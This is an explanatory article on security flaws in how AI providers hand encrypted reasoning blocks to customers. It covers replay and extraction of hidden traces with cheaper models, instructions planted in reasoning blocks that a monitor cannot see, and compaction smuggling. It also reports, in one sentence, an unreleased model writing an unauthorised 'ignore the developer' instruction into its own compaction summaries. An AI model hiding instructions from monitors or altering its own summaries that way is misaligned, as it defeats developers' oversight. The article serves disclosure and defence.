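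Both demonstrations are proofs of concept, and Panfilov and colleagues do not report how often the attack would succeed across many tasks or models. They say it leaves nothing in plain text for a monitor to catch, which is true of the instruction but not necessarily of its effects. The script that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the user contained the upload command, and a program that checked an agent's network connections could detect files going to an unfamiliar server. A user who noticed the upload would still have trouble finding the cause, because the instruction appears nowhere in the readable conversation.

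In both cases, a cheaper or older model produced the block and the stronger model acted on it. Extracting a trace works in the opposite direction, so protecting against one attack does not necessarily protect against the other. In July, an attacker could not have used Haiku 4.5 to read Fable 5's traces, but could have tried to use a block from Haiku to plant an instruction in Fable 5's history. Panfilov and colleagues do not report testing this.

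## How providers responded, from first report to second fix

Before publishing his findings on 29 May 2026, Matthew Green reported them to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. His reports covered the replay of reasoning blocks between sessions and accounts, and a side channel in which the length of the hidden reasoning revealed a secret.

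OpenAI replied that the report was not reproducible. Green then sent his test scripts, but too late, he writes in Cryptography Engineering. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in replays or side channels, but might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Green thought this was a fine decision, except that it relied on developers. He took the two replies as permission to publish.

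Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that the providers had not acknowledged any security implications. By Green's account, this describes Anthropic's answer, while OpenAI's was about whether the behaviour happened at all.

### What would have justified a fix in May

Green had shown that replay worked, but not that anyone could read a trace that a model was withholding. Anthropic's answer was defensible if a bounty programme pays only for demonstrated harm.

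OpenAI's answer is easier to understand if its testers were looking for a visible effect, because most of Green's replays had none. Suppose a replayed block changes the answer in one attempt out of ten. A tester who tries five times will see nothing with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The result may also have depended on which accounts were used, since OpenAI's server had rejected blocks from a different organisation in February. Green does not say which of his findings OpenAI tried to reproduce.

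However, the providers could run a test that Green could not, because they had the original traces. They could have given a known trace to each of their models, tried to get it back, and compared the result with the original word for word. They also knew which of their cheaper models had less training against revealing hidden reasoning. This knowledge and Green's evidence of replay were enough to suggest the July attack. At the 7.2 cents per trace that Panfilov and colleagues estimated for Haiku 4.5, decoding 1,000 long traces for this test would have cost about $72.

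Changing the servers carried more risk, because a stricter check can reject blocks that customers are using legitimately. This happened to Anthropic's customers in January, when Claude blocks from one platform stopped working on another. A hasty fix would have been most likely to disrupt customers who edit their conversation history or switch models.

Green's evidence therefore justified an immediate internal test, and recovering a single trace in that test would have justified a fix. Green wanted the providers to go further. He argued that if they thought the reasoning was worth encrypting, they should encrypt it properly, so that nobody could replay it across sessions or accounts. He could not say exactly what would go wrong otherwise, but he recommended "patching holes before you see the water coming through them".

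### The July disclosure and the August patches

Panfilov and colleagues reported a working attack to the model providers in July, according to The Indian Express. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers had collected other people's session logs from Hugging Face and Microsoft-owned GitHub, so both companies had some control over the published files. All the recipients got the full technical details and the early results of the scan of public logs.

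Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all acknowledged the report. The attacks failed when the researchers tried them again before publishing on 10 August. The providers had blocked them less than six weeks after the second report, but no one has described a fix resulting from Green's report in May.

Anthropic's spokesman, Michael Aciman, told Wired that the company had "begun building" short-term mitigations. He also denied that the researchers had accessed Anthropic's infrastructure or recovered encryption keys or personal data from its systems. The paper does not claim that they did, and the personal data came from logs that customers had published.

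Panfilov and colleagues were more confident in their summary for Snyk, writing that the providers had largely mitigated the vulnerability. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic, which may have blocked the known attack quickly while it worked on a more lasting fix.

A failed retest shows that something has changed, but an outsider cannot see what. The server may now reject a block from another conversation, or accept it and drop the trace before it reaches the decoder model. In both cases the decoder never receives the trace, so no wording of the request can recover it. But the provider may have trained the decoder to refuse, or added a filter that stops suspicious answers. The trace would then still be in the decoder's input, and a different wording might recover it.

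In the Snyk summary, Panfilov and colleagues say that the providers tightened their validation of reasoning blocks. They give the example of hashing session information into the block. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. A block with this hash would be valid only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it. They do not attribute this description to any provider, so it could come from private correspondence or from their own retests.

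That check would also be stricter than OpenAI's published rule, which covers only switches to another model family or another organisation's account. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna count as one family, the published rule would still let Luna receive a customer's own traces from Sol. OpenAI would then have needed another measure to stop the July attack.

For Google, the evidence of a patch comes from the researchers rather than the company.

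### What OpenAI disclosed in September

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 30 September, seven weeks after the paper, in a post titled *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company revealed that other people had been extracting reasoning from its models since the first week of July. Panfilov and colleagues were running their own tests at about the same time.

On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). It later found related activity among more than 15,000 users (The Tribune, *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*) and said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI did not say how many of these attempts succeeded.

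OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, but was unsure whether one actor was behind all the activity. In July, Moonshot had denied using distillation to make its Kimi K3 model.

One of the operators' methods was to replay encrypted reasoning in another conversation and ask the model there to write it out. The campaign began about a month after Green's post, so a provider had little time to act on his report before other people were trying to exploit the same weakness. The operators may have got the idea from him or found the flaw independently.

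Anthropic had also changed its position on replay by September. In May, it had told Green that replays had no security implications. In a September report on misuse, it said that Moonshot had stored Claude's reasoning blocks and got Claude to turn them back into readable traces in new sessions. Anthropic called these "cross-session replay attacks", according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI listed several changes of its own. It closed a pathway that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover the contents. It strengthened the protection of hidden reasoning across users, workspaces, organisations and families of models, and it banned or restricted fraudulent accounts. It also added checks on streamed output, which the server sends in pieces while the model is still generating the rest. These checks can hold back pieces that might expose reasoning, whereas a filter that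 waits for the complete answer would act after the customer had received most of it.

OpenAI therefore expected some traces to reach a model that would repeat them, and had not relied only on deciding which blocks a model could receive. The post also confirmed that independent researchers had reported real vulnerabilities in the transfer of reasoning between models and in compaction.

### How compaction works

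Compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter version written by a model. Agents need it because a model can only take in a limited amount of text, and because the customer's software must send the whole history with each request when the interface is stateless.

The cost of resending the history grows quickly. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The hundredth request then contains 200,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together contain

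2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens.

If the server replaces the first 50 turns with a 5,000-token version, the total falls to about 5.35 million. Providers may charge less for recently processed text, so the bill might not fall by half, but the saving would still be large.

OpenAI's *Compaction* explains the automatic version to developers. The customer sets a threshold for the length of the conversation. If the conversation exceeds it while the model is working, the server runs a compaction pass, sends the customer a compaction item, and removes older material from the model's input before continuing. The customer's software includes this item in its next request and can leave out everything before it.

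If H is the history, D is the compaction item and U is the user's next message, the following request changes from

H + U to D + U.

OpenAI encrypts this item too, and the server decrypts it when the client sends it back. The item can contain information from reasoning blocks that were in H, because the model needs the results of its earlier reasoning.

### The route that the August checks missed

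On 26 October, Xint, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, published Tim Becker's post *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*. Becker and his colleagues had found that they could put one model's reasoning into a compaction item and recover it with another model.

In the test, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, Xint generated reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol and compacted the conversation. It then gave the result to two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which returned the reasoning as visible text. The attack worked at every reasoning-effort setting Xint tried.

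According to Xint, OpenAI's August checks prevented a customer from giving Sol's reasoning block directly to another model. Compaction ran on Sol itself, so Sol was only receiving its own reasoning, which the checks allowed. But the output of that step was a new encrypted item, and the checks did not cover it. The reasoning therefore passed through two permitted steps:

reasoning block → compaction by Sol → compaction item → older model.

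This route worked with older models than the original flaw did. Even in July, before any patch, GPT-5 and o4-mini could not use reasoning blocks from the GPT-5.6 models, but compaction made Sol's reasoning available to GPT-4o, which is older than both. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do not produce hidden reasoning, so OpenAI probably had little reason to train them to keep it secret.

The root cause was that OpenAI had attached the restriction to the reasoning block instead of to the information inside it, so the restriction disappeared when the server moved that information into a compaction item. Information-flow control, a general method in software engineering, addresses this problem by making anything derived from restricted data inherit its restrictions. Here, the server would have had to record that the compaction item contained Sol's reasoning and check that record whenever a customer sent the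 item to a model.

Xint says in its summary that the flaw "allowed for" large-scale distillation of leading models. Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered, so this is a claim about what an attacker could have done. Xint also sells vulnerability-finding services and benefits from making its discoveries sound serious. But the claim is plausible, because the attack seems to have required only ordinary API access, and the July campaign shows that other people wanted the traces.

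### Earlier signs of trouble with compaction

Compaction had leaked hidden text before. In March, gu-log's *Reverse-Engineering Codex* (2026) described how Kangwook Lee, a developer, used prompt injection to expose the hidden instructions behind the compaction feature of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Lee's experiment used two API requests and 35 lines of code.

Lee's experiment showed that encrypting a compaction item was not enough to keep hidden text from the customer. The text he recovered was instructions, which are the same for many customers and much less valuable than a large collection of reasoning traces, and he did not show that reasoning could move from one model to another. Still, OpenAI could have used his result as a reason to include compaction when it reviewed its protection of reasoning blocks in July and August.

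Panfilov and colleagues also mentioned compaction in their August paper, but for a different reason. They warned that if providers tied each block tightly to its conversation history, compaction might make legitimate blocks invalid, because it changes that history. Providers might have to rebuild their compaction and model-switching features to avoid this. The warning was about breaking customers' software, not about an attack like Xint's. Still, they identified compaction as a feature that any thorough fix would have to deal with.

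Xint also found a billing error in compaction. In an 8 October post called *GhostCompact*, Becker wrote that it could have let customers use OpenAI's leading models almost for free. The error didn't involve secrecy, but it suggests that OpenAI had tested compaction less thoroughly than the rest of its API.

OpenAI reported another problem in September. During training, an unreleased model had in rare cases written unauthorised instructions into its own compaction summaries. One was to ignore messages from the developer, according to Infosecurity Magazine. No attacker was involved, but the effect resembles that of the planted reasoning blocks in the July experiments.

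### The second fix and the bounty

Xint found the compaction flaw in August, and OpenAI deployed a fix on 23 October, so the flaw remained usable for at least 53 days after Xint found it. Xint published its post three days after the fix.

OpenAI confirmed in its 30 September post that it knew about at least one compaction vulnerability, but it did not name Xint. If it meant the vulnerability Xint reported, OpenAI told the public which feature was vulnerable 23 days before it finished the fix. The post did not explain the attack, but a capable attacker could have learned from it where to look.

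OpenAI confirmed the issue to Xint and paid a $6,000 bounty. It has not publicly described the fix, and Xint's post includes no statement from OpenAI. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI now restricts which models can receive a compaction item, removes the reasoning before compaction, or relies on a filter.

Green and Xint had reported closely related weaknesses, in which the server decrypted hidden text without properly checking where the customer was sending it. Green tried for a bounty but got none, while Xint got $6,000. The main difference was that Xint could recover the reasoning reliably. A programme that rewards only working attacks gives researchers a reason to develop a weakness into an attack before they report it, which leaves the flaw open for longer.

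The $6,000 bounty was also small, a fifth of the roughly $30,000 that Panfilov and colleagues spent on API credits alone. A company that wants thousands of traces as training data could probably offer a researcher more for the method. OpenAI's programme therefore depends partly on researchers who care about publishing their work or protecting users.

OpenAI paid only slightly more, $6,500, for a flaw that gave access to its own staff's accounts. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how security researchers took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July and used them to reach OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI explained that the bounty covered only the flaw on its own side, because its programme excluded attacks on the outside company that hosted its help forum. Bounties of $6,000 and $6,500 for such different flaws suggest that the amount is a poor guide to how much harm a flaw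 could do.

### What a server-side patch does well and badly

In the Hacktron case, OpenAI confirmed a server-side fix about 14 hours after the first report, and its users didn't have to do anything. The researchers had also found a flaw in Discourse, the software that ran the forum. Discourse had a fix ready within days, but organisations that ran their own copies stayed vulnerable until they rebuilt them.

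The August patches had the same advantage. Every API request goes to the provider's servers, so a new check there applies to customers' old software as well as new. It also applies to blocks saved before the patch, provided the server checks them when customers send them back.

The compaction fix took much longer than 14 hours, possibly because OpenAI could not switch compaction off while agents were relying on it for long tasks. A new check also had to recognise compaction items that customers had already stored, or those customers' unfinished conversations would have failed.

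A provider's patch may not reach every place where its models run. Other companies also host OpenAI's models, and in September, about two months after disrupting the campaign, OpenAI said its next step was to give those deployments the same protection as its own. It also said it needed more checks against attacks that use tool output, another kind of text that the customer's software puts into a model's input.

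The AI providers could change their servers without telling anyone, because the fix needed no action from users. Discourse, by contrast, published a security advisory because its users had to know which versions were vulnerable and what to do. Without documentation, customers have no version number to check, and a developer whose saved conversation suddenly fails may not know whether the cause is a new security rule or an ordinary fault. Researchers cannot tell from a failed attack which related attacks might still succeed. Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but Xint got past the August checks without a public description of them.

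The October flaw shows why fixing one feature at a time is risky. A reasoning trace can enter a model's input in a reasoning block or a compaction item, and a provider may later add other ways to save, shorten or share a conversation. Each new feature needs the same restrictions. If the provider has to add them separately, an attacker can exploit any feature the provider misses.

OpenAI has since worked to make its models refuse to reveal the reasoning, however it arrives. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, classifiers, checks in the API and investigations of suspicious accounts. OpenAI's internal test used automated attackers that adapted their methods as they went. Their attacks had succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra. Against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the new safeguards, the average success rate was 0.2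 percent.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the August patches had not solved the problem of a strong model revealing its own reasoning. The improvement since then is large, but it was measured on OpenAI's own test, and the two figures do not separate the effect of training from that of the other safeguards.

A success rate of 0.2 percent would make bulk extraction much harder. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of 500 attempts for each trace, or 5 million for a training set of 10,000 traces. By comparison, OpenAI noticed the July campaign when it reached 16,000 requests in two days. But if most of the successes came from one reliable method, an attacker who found it would need far fewer attempts.

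## Why a patch does not recall data already exposed

A server-side patch changes how a provider handles future requests. It does not affect reasoning blocks already downloaded or traces already decoded. By August 2026, many blocks were available to download because developers publish session logs so that others can check an experiment, continue a long run or look for faults in an agent.

### What the public logs contained

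Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 session logs from GitHub and Hugging Face that still included reasoning blocks. They decoded the blocks with weaker models from the same providers and recovered 315,320 traces, 237,209 from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models. The collection also contained logs from Gemini models, but the total includes no Gemini traces.

The researchers then used language models to search the traces for private information in two passes. In the first, Haiku 4.5 flagged 27,165 traces, or 8.6 percent, as possibly sensitive. Many of the hits were placeholders, test data or the names of settings without their values. A second pass rejected these and left 1,028 traces with at least one item that looked genuine. These were 0.3 percent of all the traces but came from 328 sessions, or 4.9 percent of the logs.

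For someone deciding whether to publish a log, the session figure of 4.9 percent is more useful than the trace figure, because one leak makes the whole log unsafe. The session figure is about 15 times the trace figure because an average log contained 47 blocks, any of which could leak. Sessions that leaked usually did so more than once, averaging about three leaking blocks each.

Both percentages could be too low. The second pass judged only 6,950 of the 27,165 flagged traces, and Panfilov and colleagues do not explain what happened to the rest. The percentages could also overstate the harm, because the second judge looked only at a value's form. It was instructed to ignore any claim that a key was no longer valid and to count doubtful cases as genuine. The scan therefore counted strings that looked like working credentials, whether or not they would have let an attacker in. The researchers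 deleted the secrets after classifying and counting them.

### How the totals fit together

The best-known figures from the scan are the 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials in the paper's abstract. These cover all the logs, including benchmark runs in which agents acted for fictional people such as Alex Green. The paper's appendix separates these runs from genuine user sessions, and counts each distinct value once:

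| Type of item | All logs | Genuine user sessions | Found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| *Subtotal* | *912* | *681* | *59* |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| **Total** | **941** | **704** | **64** |

The last column covers only genuine user sessions. Panfilov and colleagues report totals of 912 overall and 704 for genuine sessions, but only the 704 includes the "other" items. With those items included, the overall total is 941.

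Excluding benchmark runs reduces the personal information by 44 percent and the credentials by 31 percent. All nine payment card numbers came from benchmark runs. However, Panfilov and colleagues note that people who run benchmarks sometimes introduce their own real secrets, so excluding those runs may leave out a few real secrets.

The 704 items also differ greatly in importance. The largest group is 279 file and repository paths. A path can reveal a username or the name of a private project, but nobody can log in with it. The 126 credentials are more dangerous. They are 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys (secret numbers that prove a user's identity when connecting to a server).

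### Secrets that were only in the reasoning

Sixty-four of the 704 items appeared nowhere in the visible history of their sessions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest two explanations. The user may have removed the item from the visible text before publishing the log, but could not remove it from the encrypted block. Or the item may have come from the model's memory feature, which carries information over from earlier conversations.

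Decoding errors could also explain some of the cases. If the decoder model got one character of a long key wrong, the result would not match the correct key in the visible text, and the key would seem to exist only in the reasoning. Of the 64 items, 11 were API keys and 24 were paths, both of which are easy to copy slightly wrong. The number of such errors is unknown.

The other 640 items were also in the visible text, so anyone could read them without decoding anything. The reasoning blocks in these logs therefore exposed at most 64 additional items, including 16 credentials. Panfilov and colleagues argue that this small share matters less than the fact that all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly. They are right about the danger for careful users, who would have had good reason to think their logs were safe.

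Careful users could even make the problem worse by asking the agent to remove all secrets from a log before publication. Suppose the log consists of visible text and 20 reasoning blocks, B₁ to B₂₀, and a password appears in both the visible text and the trace inside B₇. When the user asks for the cleanup, the software sends the model the whole history.

To remove the secrets, the model first goes through the history in its reasoning and lists each secret with its placeholder. It then edits the visible text and reports that the log is clean. The server encrypts the new reasoning trace and returns it as B₂₁. The password is now missing from the visible text but present in both B₇ and B₂₁. If the session contained five secrets in five places, B₂₁ may contain all of them in one list.

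A text search for the password finds nothing, because encryption has turned it into random-looking characters. The user cannot edit it out of the block either, because the server would reject the altered block, so they have to remove the whole block.

Panfilov and colleagues call this kind of clean-up a recurring trigger for leaks, though they do not say how many leaks it caused. In one published session, a user told GPT-5.2 Codex to prepare a repository for GitHub, and the decoded trace listed the API keys to be removed. In another, a user pasted an API key into a chat with Haiku 4.5, and the model's trace contained the full key, followed by a conclusion that the answer should not repeat it.

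### One leaked key and four remedies

Mira, a developer, gives an agent the key to a paid mapping service. In March she asks the agent to clean the session log, and it replaces the key with a placeholder. The key is still in the agent's reasoning trace, which the log stores as encoded blocks. Mira publishes the log with those blocks, and in April two strangers, Leo and Nora, each download a copy. In July Leo decodes the blocks and finds the key. Nora keeps her copy without decoding it.

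In August the AI provider patches its servers, and Nora can no longer use the July method to decode her copy. But Leo already has the key in readable form, so he can still use it at the mapping service without sending the AI provider another request.

In September Mira deletes the log. Nobody else can download it from her page, but Leo and Nora keep their copies. Others may still find it because GitHub repositories use Git, which saves earlier versions. A deleted file usually remains in the repository's history and in copies of the repository that other users have made.

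Suppose the AI provider then destroys the encryption key in October. Nora's blocks become permanently unreadable, even if people later discover new decoding methods, but Leo still has the mapping key.

In November Mira asks the mapping service for a new key and cancels the old one, so Leo's key stops working. None of the other three remedies could have stopped him, and Mira could have taken this step in March without the AI provider's help.

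Replacing the key does not reverse what Leo did with it. If he decoded it at time t₁ and Mira cancelled it at time t₂, he could use it for

t₂ − t₁,

or about four months. The patch could have prevented this only if it had come before t₁. Since Mira doesn't know when anyone decoded her log, or whether anyone did, she should check the mapping service's usage records back to March, when she published it.

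The same remedies have different effects on other kinds of exposure:

| What is exposed | Server-side patch | Destroying the encryption key | Deleting the public copy | Replacing the credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that someone has decoded | No effect | No effect | No effect on text already taken | Makes credentials in the text useless, but does not protect personal data |
| Blocks that someone has copied but not decoded | Stops the decoding methods it covers | Makes the blocks permanently unreadable | Limits further copying | Makes credentials in the blocks useless even if someone decodes them later |
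| Credentials inside the blocks | They still work for anyone who has them | They still work for anyone who has them | They still work for anyone who has them | Stops them working |
| Models trained on extracted text | Makes it harder to collect more traces | Stops further use of old blocks | Removes one source of further traces | Does not remove anything the model has learned |

Personal information is harder to deal with than credentials. Mira can get a new API key in minutes, but she cannot change her date of birth and is unlikely to move house because a log contained her address. For the 204 pieces of personal information in the genuine sessions, destroying the encryption key is the strongest protection available, but it only helps if nobody has decoded the blocks yet.

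### Models trained on extracted traces

If a developer has already trained a model on extracted traces, the provider whose model produced them has no technical way to undo the training. Training on each trace slightly changes a very large number of parameters, so its effect can't be deleted like a separate file. The developer could go back to a version of the model from before the training and start again, but only if it were willing to or a court forced it to.

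The provider would first have to show that the training happened. Panfilov and colleagues looked for evidence of this with 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts. For each question, they started the reasoning of Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, with the first 1 percent of Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning, which was sometimes just a few words. Kimi then generated the rest of the reasoning and the entire answer.

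The researchers measured how much of the wording at the start of Opus's visible answer also appeared in Kimi's. They counted shared single words and phrases of two or three words, and used the closest match from 1, 10, 50 or 100 attempts. With the inserted text, the overlap averaged over these four settings rose from 0.160 to 0.305 on science and mathematics questions, and from 0.203 to 0.289 on the others. Kimi's answers moved closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions.

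The same text barely changed the answers of Inkling, another open model. Inserting Inkling's reasoning instead did not move Kimi's answers significantly towards Inkling's. Kimi therefore seems to respond unusually strongly to Claude's reasoning, and not just to any text from another model.

This is consistent with Moonshot having trained Kimi on Claude's traces, but also with training on Claude's visible answers or on web pages where other people had posted Claude's text. The test used few questions, and the decoded traces may have contained errors. Panfilov and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish that distillation took place.

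### Why copied blocks remain at risk

Nora's blocks are safe after the August patch only as long as nobody finds another way to decode them. The server still has the key and must keep decrypting blocks for legitimate customers, so a stranger who finds a gap in its checks may be able to get an old block decrypted too. An attacker can easily store blocks and try them again whenever the provider releases a new model or feature.

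A small risk each year can become a large one over time. If the chance that someone finds a new decoding method for old blocks is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and n = 10, the result is about 65 percent. The true value of p is unknown, but researchers found two decoding routes at OpenAI in 2026. Most API keys don't last ten years, but a person's date of birth will still be just as useful to an identity thief after that time.

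The October flaw shows that a second route can survive a patch, but it does not show that this route exposed old logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, Xint recovered reasoning that it had generated itself. It is not public whether the method would have worked on blocks from before August or on other people's blocks.

Whether the compaction route worked on strangers' blocks depends on what OpenAI's servers checked when a customer asked for compaction. If they checked only that a block came from the same model, they would have compacted a stranger's block from Sol. If they also checked the account, they would have rejected it. OpenAI announced in September that it had closed a route for replaying other users' reasoning, but did not say when. An attacker may therefore have had some weeks to use the compaction route on strangers'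 blocks, or no time at all.

### Destroying the encryption key

Panfilov and colleagues describe invalidating the old keys as "the only retroactive remedy" for published blocks. The provider would create a new key for new blocks and refuse to decrypt any block that used an old key. The server would identify old blocks by the key ID in their headers, if they have one.

They write that this would make the old blocks permanently undecodable. But if the provider keeps the old key and only configures its software not to use it, an engineer could forget to apply that rule to a new feature. OpenAI's August restrictions failed similarly because they did not cover compaction. Destroying the key is safer because then no feature can decrypt the blocks, and an attacker would have to guess the key, which is practically impossible.

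The provider would have to destroy every copy, including backups and any on other companies' platforms. This could take considerable work for Anthropic, because its blocks normally work across its own API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google.

If a provider uses one global key, destroying it would affect every customer who has saved a session. Panfilov and colleagues also suggest the narrower measure of revoking individual blocks. For example, the provider could search public logs as the researchers did, list the hash of each block it finds, and refuse any block whose hash is on the list. At 32 bytes per hash, a list covering all 315,320 blocks in the scan would take only about 10 megabytes.

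The provider would have to calculate the hash from the parts of the block that nobody can change. Matthew Green found that he could alter some parts of Anthropic's blocks without causing an error, and an attacker could do the same to evade a list of whole-block hashes. A list would also miss any log that the provider never found, such as one that its owner deleted after Nora had copied it. Revocation works well for blocks that are still public, but it cannot replace destroying the key.

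### Why this breaks saved sessions

If the provider has destroyed the key, the server can't check or decrypt the reasoning blocks when a customer resumes an old session. An agent that stopped partway through a series of tool calls may be unable to continue, because some interfaces reject a request without valid reasoning from the current turn. If the session stopped after a complete answer, the customer's software can usually drop the blocks and continue from the visible text, but the model loses its earlier reasoning.

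For some tasks, this loss could be serious. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large improvement when an agent kept its reasoning and used compaction. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI chose its own example and switched on both settings together, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the reasoning. Destroying a key would also do less damage than running an agent without its old reasoning throughout, because the model would lose its reasoning only once, when the customer resumed the session, and could then start to rebuild it.

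To reduce the disruption, Panfilov and colleagues propose a transition period in which the server accepts both old and new blocks. Customers could submit their saved sessions and get new blocks made under a new key and tied to their account and session. After that, the server would reject the old format.

The provider would have to give new blocks only to the session's original owner. This could be difficult, because the old blocks work from any account. If Nora submitted the blocks from Mira's log and claimed they were hers, the provider would need a separate record of who generated them. It may have such a record for some customers, but probably not for those with zero data retention. OpenAI may find this easier than other providers, since its error messages in February referred to an organisation's ID inside the encrypted content.

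The provider would also have to keep the old key until the transition ended. A short transition would cause more failures for customers who rarely open their saved sessions, and a long one would give attackers more time to find another decoding method. The provider could start by refusing old blocks from accounts that show signs of extraction, and give everyone else a few months' notice.

### Whether any provider has retired its old keys

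As of late October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not publicly said that they had retired or destroyed the keys they used before August. In their summary for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues attribute the fix to stricter block validation and do not mention old keys.

The validation they describe adds session information to a block, so it protects only blocks made after the change. Mira's block from March does not contain that information, so the server has nothing to compare with the current session. The provider must either reject all such blocks, which would break saved sessions, or accept them and rely on other protection, such as training its models not to repeat them. The researchers' failed attacks in August do not show which option each provider chose.

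A customer could test whether the provider still has the key by resuming one of their own sessions from before August. If the model still used its old reasoning, the provider must still have the key. If the session failed or the reasoning had no effect, the result would be harder to interpret, since the server might have kept the key and rejected the block for another reason.

Until a provider says it has destroyed its old keys, anyone who published reasoning blocks before August should assume someone may still decode those blocks.

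### What people with session logs should do

People who have already published logs should start by replacing credentials, because this works whether or not anyone has decoded the logs. Raymond advises developers to check whether their logs contained API keys or passwords and to change them if necessary. But developers can check only the visible text. In the public scan, such a check would have missed 16 of the 126 credentials from genuine sessions, or about 13 percent. The August patches also stopped developers from decoding their own blocks to see what they contain.

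A developer should therefore list every credential the agent could have read, including any in configuration files, tool output and the model's memory. It is safest to replace all of them. The developer should keep the new credentials out of the old session, because the agent might repeat them in its next trace. Credentials that expire within hours and allow access to only one service would limit the damage from any future leak.

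The next step is to remove the reasoning blocks from the public copy of the log. Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing all of them, along with any other unreadable reasoning field, before publication if the agent had access to private information. The October flaw is a reason to remove compaction items too, since they can contain the same reasoning. An ordinary program should do this after the agent has finished, because asking the agent to do it could create another block containing the secrets. The program should also search the remaining text for the credentials on the developer's list.

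If the blocks are removed from the published log, other researchers can still read what the agent did, but they cannot resume the run with its reasoning intact. The publisher can keep a private copy with the blocks for as long as it is needed. If the original log was in a Git repository, the publisher should also delete it from the repository's history and ask the hosting company to remove any copies it controls.

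Private logs need protection too. Panfilov and colleagues advise users to treat any log that they shared, committed to a repository or kept with its blocks as a possible disclosure of everything the model reasoned about. This is too broad for a log that has never left its owner's computer, because nobody else could have decoded it. But copies often end up in backups, shared folders and error reports, where more people can read them than the owner intended. The researchers also expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, especially if the agents worked on live business systems, but they did not scan any private logs.

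Organisations can limit this risk by deciding how long they need to be able to resume a session and deleting the blocks after that. They can keep the visible text, for example for an audit. They should restrict access to logs that still contain blocks as strictly as they restrict access to the passwords and files the agent used. Encrypting stored logs with their own key would also help, because a thief would then need that key to reach the provider's blocks.

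People should not resume strangers' sessions that still contain reasoning blocks, since a block may hold hidden instructions that the model will follow. The patches may now stop such blocks from working in another account, but a user cannot check this. Someone who needs to continue a published run can remove the blocks and give the visible text to the model in a new session. They should still treat that text as untrusted and run the agent on a separate machine with no access to their credentials or files.

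## Designs that tie reasoning to its context

Only the provider can decide where a reasoning block will work, though customers can delete blocks from the logs they publish. Panfilov and colleagues propose several repairs in their August paper. A provider could stop sending traces to customers. For providers that keep sending them, the researchers recommend binding, which makes a block valid only for a given account, conversation, model or history.

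### Keeping the trace on the server

In this design, as with OpenAI's stored responses, the server keeps the trace and sends the customer only a random identifier to include in the next request. The identifier contains no reasoning to decode.

Panfilov and colleagues write that this "fundamentally precludes" replay and extraction, but it does so only if the server also checks who is using the identifier and with which model. Otherwise a stranger could copy an identifier from a published log, or a customer could use the identifier of an Opus 4.8 trace in a request to Haiku 4.5, and the server would supply the trace as it did in July. These checks are easy to add because the server can store the account and model names with the trace.

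A bigger advantage is that the provider can delete the trace, which makes every copy of the identifier useless, including those in old logs and backups.

Panfilov and colleagues mention the cost of the database and the added complexity of the interface. The traces need only modest disk space. At about four characters per token, a 12,000-token trace takes up 48 kilobytes, so a billion of them would fill 48 terabytes. Finding the right trace quickly from any data centre and deleting it on time are probably harder than storing it.

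Customers also lose some control over their conversation history. In the OpenAI forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complained that the server would not export encrypted reasoning from stored responses, so the developer could not move a conversation to another project partway through or continue it after 30 days.

A provider can store conversations for a much shorter time. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe message threads, a trial feature introduced on 2 November, in which the server keeps the conversation and the customer sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. This suits an agent that makes one tool call after another, but a customer who wants to resume the next day still needs a transcript.

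Server-side storage conflicts with zero data retention. A trace is part of the model's output and often repeats the customer's prompt, so a provider that keeps it after the request breaks its promise. The provider would need a separate stateless route for these customers, with the same risks as before. OpenAI offers a version of zero retention that adds safety monitoring and requires customers to set up storage they control. A provider could put traces in similar storage, but customers could copy them, so it would have to encrypt them first, which would turn them back into reasoning blocks.

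There are obstacles besides zero retention, probably including cost and convenience. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 unless it expressly authorises an exception, yet it still sends customers encrypted blocks from both models.

### Deriving a key from the context

A key derivation function calculates new keys from a master key and a label. The same inputs always give the same key, but someone who has one derived key cannot work out the master key or any other derived key. With HKDF, a common function of this kind, a provider could calculate

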